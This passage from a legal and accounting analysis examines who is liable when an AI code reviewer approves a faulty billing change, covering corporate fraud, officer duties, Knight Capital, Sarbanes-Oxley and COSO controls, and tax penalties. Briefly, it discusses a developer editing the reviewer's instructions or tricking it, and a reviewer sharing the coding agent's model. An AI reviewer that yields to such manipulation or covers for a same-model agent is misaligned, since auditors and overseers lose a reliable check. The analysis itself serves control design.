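The quality of code review matters most when the developer is dishonest. The company would argue that its AI reviewer was a reasonable procedure, and might have good evidence that it catches suspicious code. The prosecution would ask how easily an insider could get around it. The developer might have edited the reviewer's instructions in the same pull request as the code under review, which Copilot allows, and no person had to approve changes to the billing files. The company would have to prove its defence, so it would need records of why it considered this arrangement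 safe.

American law goes further for some products. In *United States v. Park* (1975), inspectors had found signs of rodents in a warehouse of Acme Markets, a national supermarket chain, and again when they returned. Acme's president, John Park, had delegated sanitation to others. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so. Under this *responsible-officer doctrine*, the prosecution does not have to prove that the executive knew about or intended the violation, but an executive who was powerless to prevent it has a defence.

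The doctrine works just as well if the only reviewer was software. Suppose an AI reviewer approves a faulty change to an insulin pump, and the fault makes the pump illegal to sell under the Act. Prosecutors could charge an executive with authority over the pump's safety without finding out whether anyone had read the code. They could not use the doctrine for the double charge, because courts apply it mainly to laws that protect the public from dangerous products, such as contaminated food. The doctrine also depends on the executive's actual authority, which the review log may not show.

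### What directors and officers have to watch

Shareholders can sometimes sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. The main rules come from Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. In *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware court held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings important information to them. Under later case law, directors breach this duty if they completely fail to set up such a system, or if they have one and consciously ignore the information it produces. Most Delaware companies protect their directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith.

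*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety and had no rule requiring managers to report problems. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed because food safety was the company's central legal risk and the managers' general reports on operations were not enough.

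In January 2023, a court ruled in a case involving McDonald's that officers also have a duty of oversight, usually limited to their own area. Shareholders alleged that the head of human resources had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment, and the court allowed that claim to go forward. In March it dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the problem. Even a poor response is not bad faith if the directors were genuinely trying to deal with the problem.

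The 2022 ruling on SolarWinds is a closer comparison for software. Hackers had hidden malicious code in updates that the company sent to thousands of customers. Shareholders alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years. The court dismissed the case because the alleged lapse did not amount to bad faith.

The billing company's directors would probably be safe if a committee received regular reports on financial systems, even if none mentioned the AI reviewer, because directors do not have to know who approves each change. The chief technology officer would be at greater risk of liability after several warnings about faults in AI-approved billing code. Shareholders would still have to prove that the officer deliberately ignored the warnings, which is much harder than proving that a competent officer would have acted on them. Executives who certify the company's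 controls have separate duties.

### Should the law give software's "knowledge" to the company?

Diamantis (2020) argues in *The Extended Corporate Mind* that a company's mind could include the algorithms it uses to make decisions. The argument builds on a philosophical theory that a person's mind can include tools that help them think, such as a calculator or a card index. On this view, if an algorithm does an employee's job, courts should treat the company as having the mental state it would have if employees had shown the same pattern of behaviour. Diamantis later proposed treating some algorithms as employees.

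Diamantis argued in a 2019 summary on the Oxford Law Blogs that the chance to avoid liability tempts companies to automate before they have tested their software enough. Looking for a guilty programmer will not solve this, because in most cases nobody designed the algorithm to break the law. Some employees may have been reckless or negligent, but many of the most important laws on corporate misconduct require knowledge or purpose.

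Under this proposal, the billing company would probably still be innocent of fraud. If a human reviewer had missed the double charge once, a jury would see a mistake, and the company should get the same benefit of the doubt when its AI reviewer misses one. The result might be different if the AI reviewer spent a year approving billing errors that favoured the company and rejecting the corrections. A jury could infer that employees who did this meant to overcharge, and Diamantis would let it draw the same conclusion about the company.

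One objection is that the company could be guilty of a crime even if everyone in it was innocent. Gervais and Nay agree that the law often infers or constructs intent, and that courts attribute mental states to companies, which have no minds. But they warn that stretching the idea of a guilty mind too far could damage the credibility of criminal law, and they think civil liability and regulation are often more suitable. Defenders of the proposal can reply that companies are already liable for crimes their managers forbade, but in those cases at least one employee is guilty.

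The comparison with employees may also be unreliable, because people who repeatedly make errors in their employer's favour usually have a motive, while an AI reviewer might do so because of a quirk in its training. A court could reduce this problem by letting the company prove an innocent cause, but that would require good evidence about how the system works. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes formal measures of corporate knowledge that could produce such evidence, although measuring what a system could retrieve would not show that anyone meant to deceive a customer.

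*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes that the law presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, rather than search for a mental state. If an offence or civil claim requires a person to have acted recklessly, knowingly or purposely, the law would instead hold the people and companies behind an AI system to a standard of reasonable care.

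Ayres and Balkin mainly argue that requiring proof of a person's actual state of mind protects people in a way that AI programs do not need. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), for example, the Supreme Court required such proof in prosecutions for threats because people might otherwise be afraid to say lawful things. An AI program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear of prosecution. Ayres and Balkin conclude that the public should not bear the harm that would come from giving AI programs this protection.

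Gervais and Nay cite Ayres and Balkin's article as an example of denying that AI systems can have intentions while underestimating how often the law already does not require real mental states. They disagree less than this suggests, since Ayres and Balkin would themselves have courts ascribe intentions to AI programs. Both pairs would also hold people and companies responsible rather than punish the AI system.

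A more serious problem is that the defendants would be people and companies, and the threat of liability can deter them from useful activities. A company might avoid a good AI reviewer if configuring it carelessly once could make the company liable for fraud. Ayres and Balkin could answer that the company only has to take reasonable care, and that the two applications they work through, defamation and copyright, mostly concern civil liability. They also argue that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not lower anyone's duty of care. But in the billing example, their rule could raise it. A human reviewer who carelessly missed the double charge would not have committed fraud, but a company that carelessly relied on an AI reviewer could be liable as if it had intended to overcharge its customers.

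## Financial controls that executives must certify

A fraud charge usually fails if nobody knew about the fault, but rules on financial controls can still apply. They concern the checks a company had in place and an executive's signed statement that those checks were adequate, so a company can break these rules by accident. In 2013 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) penalised the stockbroker Knight Capital over a software release that nobody had double-checked.

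### Knight Capital's missed server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. A Knight router called SMARS split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), SMARS still contained the code for Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the shares elsewhere in the program and did not retest Power Peg.

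In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, which was safe only if Knight deleted the old code everywhere. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

Before the market opened on August 1, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. When trading began, the seven updated servers worked correctly. On the eighth server, the reused setting started Power Peg, which no longer counted shares and so never stopped. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven good servers, which then started running Power Peg too. In 45 minutes, 212 customer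 orders led to more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with billions of dollars of unwanted shares and lost more than $460 million.

The SEC charged Knight under Rule 15c3-5, the *market access rule*, which requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls and supervisory procedures "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of that access. Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). The case was the first enforcement action under the rule.

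The SEC found that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have revealed the missed server and prevented the event. The lack of that check was one of several breaches. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and no automatic stop when the firm's total exposure passed a limit.

The SEC did not have to show that anyone at Knight knew about the fault. It called the violations willful, but here the word means only that "the person charged with the duty knows what he is doing". The person does not have to know that they are breaking a rule.

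### Whether an AI check would have met the rule

Rule 15c3-5, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), does not require a person to check software changes. The SEC noted that no second technician had reviewed Knight's release, but it did not specify, in its finding about the double-check, who or what should perform it. An automated check could probably have counted, although Knight settled, so no court considered the question.

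However, an AI reviewer that read only the pull request might well have approved it, because the new code worked on the seven servers that received it. The mistake happened during deployment. A short script comparing the files on all eight servers would have found it within seconds, without any AI. An AI reviewer could have helped earlier by pointing out that the new code reused a setting that could still start Power Peg.

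A broker must also review at least once a year whether its controls are effective. Knight's initial assessment mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. A broker that confirmed only that its AI reviewer had run on every change would make the same mistake, because the reviewer could still miss serious faults.

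The rule is stricter about controls on the orders themselves, such as size limits, which must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker can hand over some regulatory checks by contract, but only to a customer that is itself a registered broker, and the original broker remains responsible for the overall system. The exclusive control requirement does not expressly cover code review. But a broker that rented an AI system to screen its orders might struggle to show exclusive control if the supplier could update the model at any time.

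### Two chief executives who signed

Each year, the broker's chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the firm has carried out its review. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC found the certificate defective because a firm can have processes without adequate controls. The wording was a drafting error that the chief executive had not noticed. Before signing, the chief executive had received a report on the firm's reviews, in which eight senior employees gave their own certifications. In its order, the SEC treated the defective certificate as a breach by Knight and did not charge the chief executive.

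The SEC charged Paul Davis, the chief executive of Wilson-Davis, a small Utah broker. He had signed certificates for 2012, 2013 and 2014 with similar wording about "processes". According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Byron B. Barkley and Paul N. Davis* (2016), Davis was not familiar with the rule, did not know who at the firm was responsible for complying with it, and made no reasonable inquiries about the annual review. The firm had done little or no real review. An assistant had signed a checklist for testing the controls without testing them for the firm's own traders.

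Davis paid a $25,000 penalty, also without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2016) said it had never before charged a broker's chief executive over this certificate, although it had adopted the rule six years earlier.

The main difference between the two chief executives seems to be that one had received a report and the other had not asked. Neither had to read any code. By analogy, a broker's chief executive can probably certify controls that include an AI reviewer, but should first find out what the reviewer may approve, who tested it and what the tests found. A chief executive who did not know that software was approving the changes would be closer to Davis's position.

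### What Sarbanes-Oxley requires

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Unlike the market access rule, which applies only to brokers, the Act applies to most companies with shares listed in the United States, including the one in the billing example. Three sections of the Act require statements about a company's accounts or the controls behind them.

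| Section | Who makes the statement | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 302 | The chief executive and chief financial officer, in each annual and quarterly report | As far as they know, the report is not materially false or misleading and the accounts present the company fairly. They are responsible for the controls, have evaluated them, and have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses |
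| 404 | Management, once a year; at larger companies, the outside auditor also gives an opinion | Whether the company's internal control over financial reporting was effective at the end of the year |
| 906 | The chief executive and chief financial officer, with each periodic report that contains accounts | The report complies with the securities laws and presents the company fairly. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report commits a crime |

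The maximum penalty under section 906 is a $1 million fine and 10 years in prison, or $5 million and 20 years if the officer acted willfully. A statement is *material* if a reasonable investor would consider it important.

In the billing example, neither officer knew that the accounts omitted $5 million of sales, so neither committed a crime under section 906. Their section 302 statement about the accuracy of the report is also limited to what they knew. But their statement that they had evaluated the company's controls has no such limit, and it would be hard to defend if nobody had evaluated how the company approved changes to its billing software.

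Section 404 depends even less on anyone's knowledge. Management may not call the controls effective if they had a *material weakness* at the end of the year. A material weakness is a flaw that creates a reasonable possibility that the company will not prevent or catch a material error in its accounts in time. If the billing company had such a weakness, its report was wrong even if everyone who worked on it was honest. By contrast, shareholders who sue directors for poor oversight must prove bad faith.

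### How change control supports the certificate

The chief executive and chief financial officer cannot check every invoice, so their statements depend on layers of controls. *From Theory to Practice* (2026), a presentation by the accounting firm KPMG, explains how companies identify these controls. A company first looks for the points where an error could make its accounts materially wrong. In one of KPMG's examples, the company ships goods but never invoices them. In another, it sends invoices but never records them. Either error would leave the recorded revenue incomplete.

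The company then finds the controls that should prevent or catch that error. Many are automated, such as the transfer of each invoice from the billing system to the ledger. Automated controls depend on *IT general controls*, which govern who can access the systems and how the company develops, changes and operates them. If anyone could alter the billing code without proper approval, an auditor could not assume that a transfer that worked in March still worked in October.

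The billing module falls within the audit because it creates data that ends up in the ledger. KPMG says auditors can no longer look at approval tickets alone and must also understand the tools companies use to develop and deploy changes. For the billing company, these would include the code platform, its merge settings and the AI reviewer.

To test change control, an auditor starts with a list of all changes to the module during the year. The list should come from a complete source, such as the deployment log, because a list of approved requests would leave out any change that bypassed approval. KPMG describes a life sciences audit in which the team concluded that nobody had made unauthorised changes to accounting workflows. But the logs covered only IT staff, and the company's controller, a senior accountant, could also change the settings.

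The auditor then selects a sample, often between 25 and 60 changes if the control operates many times a day. For each change, the auditor checks who wrote, tested and approved it, and whether the approval came before deployment. A manager's description of the process is not enough. In another audit that KPMG describes, the team relied on such a description and did not check whether developers were testing their own changes.

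Random sampling is likely to reveal a habit of skipping approval but unlikely to find a single bad change. If 10% of changes had no approval, a random sample of 25 would miss all of them about 7% of the time, and a sample of 60 about 0.2% of the time. But if the billing company made 3,000 changes to the module in a year, a sample of 60 would have a 2% chance of including the one that caused the trouble.

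Even if the auditor happened to pick that change, it would seem to pass, because the log shows that an account other than the author's approved it before the merge. To judge how much to rely on this approval, the auditor has to decide what kind of control the AI reviewer is.

### A second reviewer, an automated control or no control

Treating the AI reviewer as equivalent to a second human reviewer fits badly with AS 2201, the main US standard for auditing internal controls, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The standard has the auditor determine whether the *person* performing a control has the authority and competence to do it well. An auditor can assess an engineer's competence by asking about their training and what they look for in a billing change, whereas a sample of AI approvals shows only that the platform recorded them.

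KPMG describes a related mistake at an insurance company. The auditors tested a manual procedure for separating authors from approvers, although the real control was an automated workflow in the company's development software. They did not examine the settings that determined who could approve what.

The billing company's approval process is better described as two automated controls. The platform blocks any merge that lacks an approval, and the AI reviewer decides whether to give one. The block is ordinary software that follows a fixed rule, so an auditor can test it by inspecting the setting and trying to merge an unapproved change. If the company also controls who can change the setting, a small test can support a conclusion about the whole year.

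The AI reviewer's decision needs a different test, because one correct approval is little evidence that the next will be correct. The most relevant guidance is COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (February 2026). COSO is a joint body of five American accounting and auditing organisations, and its 2013 framework is the one companies most commonly use for their section 404 assessments. In the new guidance, COSO describes generative AI as "probabilistic, not deterministic" and tells companies to treat its outputs as "claims requiring validation".

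COSO recommends "independent validation steps (human or automated)" when companies release AI-related changes. This recommendation covers changes to AI systems, and COSO leaves ordinary change management to older guidance, so it applies to the billing module only by analogy. It still suggests that an automated reviewer can count as a control.

COSO also says human checking should be proportionate to the risk. Where the stakes are high, it suggests separating the AI's assistance from the authoritative decision. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* recommends appropriate human oversight of AI outputs that could affect material amounts in the accounts. Both recommendations make it harder to justify approving billing changes without human review. But COSO's guidance is not law, and Deloitte warns against reading it as a prescriptive rulebook.

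How much evidence the auditor needs depends on what COSO calls *reliance*. A company relies on AI when it depends on the AI's output as part of the evidence that a financial control works. For example, a company relies on an AI system that matches accounting entries to supporting documents if a manager approves the result using only that output. The company is not relying on the system if someone repeats the matching for all the entries or a sample and documents the review.

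Because the billing company relied completely on its AI reviewer, COSO would expect it to have documented the prompt, configuration and model version, explained how it chose samples for testing, recorded how it resolved exceptions, and kept enough evidence to show that the control worked. The company's log contains neither the reviewer's model version nor its instructions. *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the accounting firm BDO, adds that IT general controls become significantly more important when a company relies on AI. The company would need to control changes to the AI reviewer as well as changes to the billing module.

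COSO lists several ways to test an AI control, including human review of a sample, tests with known answers, comparison with independent models, continuous monitoring and outside validation. The most direct would be the test with planted faults, which would also help the company defend against a negligence claim. If the AI reviewer caught all of 60 randomly chosen faults, the auditor could be about 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of faults of that kind. The test would have to include faults like the one in the example, where the invoice is correct but the ledger does not import it. If the supplier replaced the model in June, a test from March would provide little evidence about how the control worked in the second half of the year.

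Without such evidence, the auditor would probably not count the AI reviewer as a control, even if it catches most faults. This is the most likely outcome for the billing company, which kept poor records and let one manager set the reviewer's powers. COSO recommends separating the power to configure an AI system from the authority to approve its outputs. In its example of an AI agent that posts accounting entries automatically, more than one party must approve any change to the confidence threshold for posting.

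### Whether the $5 million reveals a material weakness

Whether a missing control amounts to a material weakness depends partly on the company's size. Accountants often start by comparing an error with 5% of pre-tax profit, though they also have to consider the circumstances. The missing $5 million is 12.5% of a $40 million profit, which would probably be material, but only 1.25% of a $400 million profit.

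The auditor must also consider how large the error could have become. Suppose the larger company's accounting system would have rejected $50 million of invoices if a few more customers had switched plans. A reasonable possibility of that happening could make the weakness material, even though the actual error was small.

The company might have made up for the poor review with another control, such as a monthly comparison of total invoices in the billing system with sales in the ledger. This would have shown a growing gap, whether a person or an AI had approved the code. KPMG lists such comparisons of counts and totals among the evidence that auditors expect for transfers between systems.

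The comparison would fail, however, if the report behind it left out invoices with an unfamiliar status code. KPMG tells auditors to check a report's filters and gives status codes as an example. The company might also have noticed customer payments with no matching invoice in the ledger. If a control like this had worked reliably, the company could have corrected the accounts before publishing them, and the auditor would have had less reason to worry about the AI reviewer.

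In the example, nothing caught the error. If the error is material, the company would normally have to correct its published accounts and withdraw its statement that its controls were effective, even if no one identifies a careless engineer. Any personal penalty for the two officers would depend largely on what they knew and how seriously they had evaluated the controls.

### When the same model writes and approves

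Segregation of duties is meant to prevent self-review, which KPMG says "cannot be considered a control". If the coding agent and the AI reviewer are two accounts running the same model, an auditor could reasonably ask whether this is self-review, even though the log lists two names.

One purpose of the rule is to catch honest mistakes. Suppose the agent puts 20 serious faults into the billing code in a year. A reviewer that misses 10% of them lets 2 through. If the reviewer is the same model as the agent and misses half of the faults it would have made itself, it lets 10 through. These figures are invented, but the company can measure its own. It should test the reviewer on faults its coding agent has made, because faults planted by people may be easier for the model to spot. COSO's suggestion to compare several models also assumes that they are independent, and buying them from different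 suppliers is not enough to establish that.

The other purpose is to make fraud harder, and here it matters less which models are used than who controls them. A developer who can instruct the coding agent and edit the AI reviewer's instructions can make and approve a change alone, even if the models come from rival companies. If separate people control the two systems, a dishonest developer needs an accomplice or a way to trick the reviewer. This is true even if both systems run the same model, although a reviewer that shares the coding agent's model may still be poor at catching mistakes.

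An auditor would want to know who can change each AI system's instructions, permissions and settings. BDO recommends checking whether a company's regular reviews of user access cover its AI agents' accounts. It would be an obvious problem if a coding agent's account could also approve changes.

The billing company's simplest solution would be to require a named person to approve changes to the billing files, which its platform already allowed. It could also let the AI reviewer approve most of these changes and have an engineer who works on neither system examine a sample. COSO accepts risk-based sampling as a form of human review, but the sampled changes may already be live when the engineer sees them. Human approval before the merge is safer for changes that could affect a large share of revenue.

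### The British approach: naming the manager in advance

Sarbanes-Oxley requires two top executives to certify a company's accounts. Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which covers banks and other financial firms, also applies to managers below that level. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, so if a bank's computers fail, the regulator can look up who was in charge of them.

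In April 2018 TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved its services to a new computer platform. SABIS, the technology arm of TSB's Spanish parent company, had built the platform with help from other suppliers. Customers immediately had trouble using online, mobile and telephone banking, and the problems affected all 550 branches. TSB did not fully resolve them until December.

Carlos Abarca, then TSB's chief information officer, was responsible for the bank's relationship with SABIS. Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2 requires senior managers to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulatory requirements. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which is part of the Bank of England, explains in its *Final Notice* (2023) why it decided that Abarca had broken this rule.

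About two weeks before the move, SABIS sent TSB a letter expressing confidence that the platform was ready. Some tests were unfinished, and the letter referred to assurances that other suppliers had given or were expected to give. Parts of it described intentions or expectations rather than completed work, and some of the suppliers' assurances came with caveats. Abarca did not check whether SABIS had examined those assurances critically. In a paper recommending that TSB go ahead, he said that SABIS was ready and that TSB could rely on the letter, but the board never received the letter.

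The regulator found that Abarca had relied too heavily on the letter and had not ensured that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after problems with services that had gone live earlier. It set the fine at £116,600, or 15% of Abarca's annual income of about £777,000, and reduced it to £81,620 because Abarca settled early. It did not find that Abarca had acted dishonestly, deliberately or recklessly. According to the law firm Linklaters, this was the first enforcement action for breach of the Senior Manager Conduct Rules, and regulators had already fined TSB itself a total of £48.5 million.

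The technical causes lay mostly in the platform's configuration, capacity and code. The regulator asked whether Abarca, the manager responsible for the supplier, had done enough to check the supplier's work. It did not have to trace a particular fault to him or find out who had approved it.

The same reasoning would apply if a bank let an AI reviewer approve changes to its payment software. An AI reviewer's note that a change is low risk resembles the letter from SABIS, because someone can accept either assurance without checking the basis for it. The responsible manager would not have to read every change, but reasonable steps would probably include testing the reviewer on the bank's own code, limiting what it could approve, and reassessing it after an incident or a model update. A manager who had done all this would have a good defence even if a faulty change got through.

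The case does not settle how far such responsibility extends. The law firm Macfarlanes notes that the regulator's findings concerned Abarca's own conduct, and that it would be interesting to see whether a future case holds a senior manager liable for the failings of subordinates. If a junior engineer had quietly widened an AI reviewer's powers, the bank's chief information officer could argue that reasonable supervision would not have revealed it. But in the billing example, the manager's change stayed in the settings history for months, where anyone responsible for the system could have found it.

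## Who answers for a tax return that software got wrong

The billing company prepared its US tax return from the same ledger as its accounts, so the return also left out $5 million of sales. The company owes the missing tax whether or not anyone was careless. To dispute the penalty, it has to show how much care it took. American courts have decided many such disputes about people who relied on lawyers, accountants or tax programs, but apparently none about a return that was wrong because someone relied on generative AI.

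### What the signature does

Section 6062 of the Internal Revenue Code requires the president, treasurer, chief accounting officer or another authorised officer to sign a corporation's income tax return. The company cannot easily disown a signed return later, because the law presumes that the person whose name appears on it had authority to sign. An AI agent is not an officer, so a company needs a person to sign its return even if software prepared all of it.

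The officer who signs a company's tax return declares, under penalties of perjury, that they have examined the return and that it is true, correct and complete to the best of their knowledge and belief. The declaration covers the return, not the code that produced its figures, so an officer who has never heard of the AI reviewer can sign honestly. The company is still responsible for what the return contains.

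The company owes the tax and any penalty for inaccuracy. The officer commits a crime only if they willfully sign a return that they do not believe to be true, which carries a maximum sentence of three years in prison. The officer in the billing example believed the figures and so did not commit this crime.

### Duties a taxpayer cannot hand over

The leading case on relying on someone else is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Boyle* (1985). Robert Boyle, the executor of his mother's estate, hired a lawyer to handle it, gave him all the records and asked several times about the tax return. The lawyer promised to file it "in plenty of time" but had left the deadline off his office calendar, and the return went in three months late. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) charged the estate a penalty of $17,124.45.

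The law excuses a late return if the delay had a *reasonable cause* and did not result from willful neglect. The Court accepted that hiring a lawyer was prudent, but held unanimously that relying on the lawyer to file was not a reasonable cause. Congress had placed the duty to file on the executor, and nobody needs special training to find out a deadline and make sure it is met. The executor's duty is non-delegable in the same sense as the duties of hospitals and schools.

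The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the rule to electronic filing in *Wayne Lee v. United States* (2023). Lee, a Florida surgeon, reviewed his returns for 2014, 2015 and 2016 and signed the form that authorised his accountant to send them. The accountant never sent them, apparently because his firm's software could not handle such complex returns. Lee found out when an IRS agent visited his office in December 2018. He owed more than $70,000 in penalties and had lost the right to use a $288,409 overpayment from 2014.

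Lee argued that he had nothing left to do after signing the form. The court answered that authorising someone to file is not the same as filing, and that he still had to supervise the accountant and make sure the return had been filed. He could have asked beforehand whether the firm had suitable software. Lee had already sued the accountant and settled, but the accountant's liability to him did not reduce what he owed the IRS.

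By analogy, a company that tells an AI agent to file its return will probably have to pay the late-filing penalty if the agent fails to do so. The agent's message that it has filed the return would not excuse the company, just as the lawyer's promise did not excuse Boyle. The company should check that the IRS has accepted the return, because an electronic return does not count as filed until it is accepted.

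The rule is harsh on taxpayers who did everything they knew to do. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an independent office within the IRS, has proposed that Congress let taxpayers plead reasonable cause when they relied on a preparer to file electronically, but this is not yet law.

### When advice excuses a mistake

The billing company filed on time, so its problem is accuracy. A separate penalty covers this, at 20% of the tax underpaid because of negligence or a *substantial understatement*, meaning an error above a certain size. A taxpayer can avoid the penalty by proving reasonable cause and good faith. The most important factor is usually how much effort the taxpayer made to work out the right tax.

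Relying on a professional's advice about tax law can help a taxpayer avoid a penalty. In *Boyle*, the Supreme Court distinguished such advice from filing deadlines, because most people cannot tell when an adviser is wrong about the law. Hiring an expert would be of little use if the taxpayer had to get a second opinion on every answer.

The usual test comes from the U.S. Tax Court's *Neonatology Associates, P.A. v. Commissioner* (2000). The taxpayer must show that:

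1. the adviser was a competent professional with enough expertise to justify the reliance;
2. the taxpayer gave the adviser the necessary and accurate information;
3. the taxpayer actually relied in good faith on the adviser's judgment.

The test assumes a human adviser or a firm of them. A client can check whether an accountant has a licence, but language models have no equivalent licence, and a high score on a tax exam would not show that a model is reliable on the client's question. The third condition refers to the adviser's judgment, and Treasury regulations define advice as a communication of the analysis or conclusion of "a person" other than the taxpayer. A software company is a legal person, so one could argue that a fixed answer written by its staff is its conclusion. That argument is weaker for an answer that a model generated and nobody at the company has seen.

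The billing company would fail the second condition even if an excellent human accountant had prepared its return, because the ledger it provided was missing $5 million. The AI reviewer's note that the code change was low risk does not help the company either, because the note did not address tax.

A 2011 U.S. Tax Court case, *Woodsum v. Comm'r*, suggests how a court might treat income omitted from a return. Stephen Woodsum and Anne Lovett gave their tax preparers more than 160 forms reporting payments to them. The preparers produced a 115-page return that showed $29.2 million of income but left out $3.4 million from a financial contract that Woodsum had personally helped to end. The couple signed the return and later paid the tax, but contested a penalty of $104,295.

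The court upheld the penalty. It found no sign that the preparers had used their judgment in leaving the income out, so the couple had not relied on advice. The Tax Adviser (2011) reported that the couple also had no evidence of a clerical error, and that the court said the defence would have failed even with such evidence, because taxpayers must still review their preparers' work.

The billing company is in a stronger position on the first of these points because its log records exactly how the sales were left out. Thousands of invoices are also easier to overlook than one large payment that you arranged yourself. But an AI reviewer that approved a faulty status code made no more of a tax judgment than the preparers did.

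### What the tax software cases have in common

Taxpayers have blamed software for decades, mostly without success. In *Michael G. Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), a U.S. Tax Court case, Bunney had left out a $64,054 gain on the sale of a home and deducted $11,000 for buying a horse, among other errors. He argued that the tax form was complicated and he had used a tax program. The court upheld the penalty on these items because such software "is only as good as the information one inputs into it". It cancelled the penalty on another item because the law had been unclear and his position was reasonable.

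In 2010, the U.S. Tax Court upheld penalties against Aileen Lam, who ran a real estate business. She had used TurboTax, the best-known American tax program, and had confused investment losses with business expenses two years in a row. In her defense, she compared herself to Timothy Geithner, then the Treasury Secretary, who had also made mistakes while using TurboTax. The court accepted that her errors were honest but upheld the penalties because she had neither asked a professional nor looked at the IRS's website.

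The exception is the U.S. Tax Court's *Olsen v. Comm'r* (2011). Kurt Olsen, a patent lawyer, had to report interest his wife had received from a trust, which involved a form the couple had never seen. He bought a more advanced version of his tax program to deal with it. He entered the trust's name and tax number correctly but made a mistake copying the rest, and the interest did not appear on the return. Neither his review of the return nor the program's checks revealed the error. The court cancelled the $1,859 penalty.

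Olsen won because he made one isolated mistake after taking sensible precautions, whereas Bunney made several errors and showed no reasonable cause for them, and Lam repeated hers. The software worked in all three cases. *Olsen* was decided under a simplified procedure and does not count as precedent. In the law review article *You're Only as Good as Your Tax Software*, Marr called the decision a wrongful approval of "the TurboTax defense".

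Two pending cases concern what happens when the program gives the wrong answer. One is *Huang v. United States* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Jiaxing Huang had received money from her parents abroad to help her buy a house. TurboTax told users that people who receive gifts "don't report anything", which is wrong for large gifts from abroad. Huang reported the gifts as soon as she learned of the rule, but the IRS still penalised her. The judge refused to dismiss her claim, noting that she said she had entered the right data and followed the program's advice.

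In May 2026 the same court let a similar claim proceed in *Zhang v. Internal Revenue Service* (2026). Jinming Zhang had used TurboTax in a year when she received $287,108 in wedding gifts from her family in China, according to Thomson Reuters' *Foreign gift penalty suit partially survives IRS attempt to dismiss*. The court also let her pursue her claim that no IRS manager had properly approved the penalty.

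Neither ruling decides that a program can be an adviser. The judge in *Huang* cited *Olsen* as authority that good-faith reliance on tax software can be a defence, but the court in *Olsen* excused a copying error, not reliance on the program's advice. In 2018 the district court now hearing *Huang* rejected a TurboTax defence after looking at the evidence, which it has not yet done in *Huang*. Bloomberg Tax's *IRS's Penalty Policy for Foreign Gifts Discourages Compliance* argues that punishing people who come forward promptly will discourage others from doing so.

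### A company whose software produced too few forms

The closest case to the billing example is *Dealers Auto Auction of Southwest LLC v. Commissioner*, which the Tax Court decided in April 2025. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Dealers Auto Auction of Southwest LLC v. Commissioner* explains that the company auctioned cars in Phoenix and had to report every cash payment of more than $10,000 to the IRS. The company used software to create the reports, but many for 2016 were missing, and it blamed the software.

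The IRS argued that a software malfunction can never be a reasonable cause. The court rejected this "blanket assertion" but still upheld the penalties of $118,140, according to Gray Reed's *Tax Court Ruling Could Impact AI Software Tax Reporting* (2025). The software had produced 212 reports for 2014 but only 116 for 2016, a fall of 45%. Ling writes in *LLC lacks reasonable cause for information reporting failures* that the company said it had believed the software was working because it was producing some reports, but could not explain why so few had seemed normal.

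The company also gave the court almost no evidence of how it had installed and used the software or trained its staff. The accountant Steve Hamilton finds the outcome unfair, because the company had bought software and tried to comply but paid the same penalty as one that had ignored the rules. Still, under the ruling, a company with better records might avoid the penalty. The ruling also suggests that a company may trust its software until the output looks wrong.

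### What the IRS has said about AI

The IRS has told taxpayers not to depend on AI for complicated tax questions and to check any figures it gives them, according to RealClearMarkets' *Why Taxpayers Shouldn't Rely Exclusively On AI* (2026). The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Is AI Generated Tax Advice Making the Grade?* (2024) gave a similar warning about chatbots. Although these warnings do not bind a court, they make it harder for a taxpayer, especially a company that can afford an accountant, to argue that relying on a chatbot alone was prudent.

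In June 2026, the IRS office that regulates the conduct of tax practitioners issued an alert on AI. The alert applies existing rules on competence, diligence and confidentiality to the use of AI. WICPA's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners* (2026) quotes its statement that "final decisions must always rest with qualified professionals". A practitioner remains fully responsible for work produced with AI.

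Gray Reed points out that no case has settled whether a client can rely on an accountant who used AI. If the accountant checked the AI's answer and adopted it, the client has relied on a professional's judgment in the ordinary way. If the accountant passed it on unread, the client received no professional judgment but had no way of knowing that. *Boyle* supports the client here because it does not require clients to monitor their advisers on points of law.

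### What the billing company would owe
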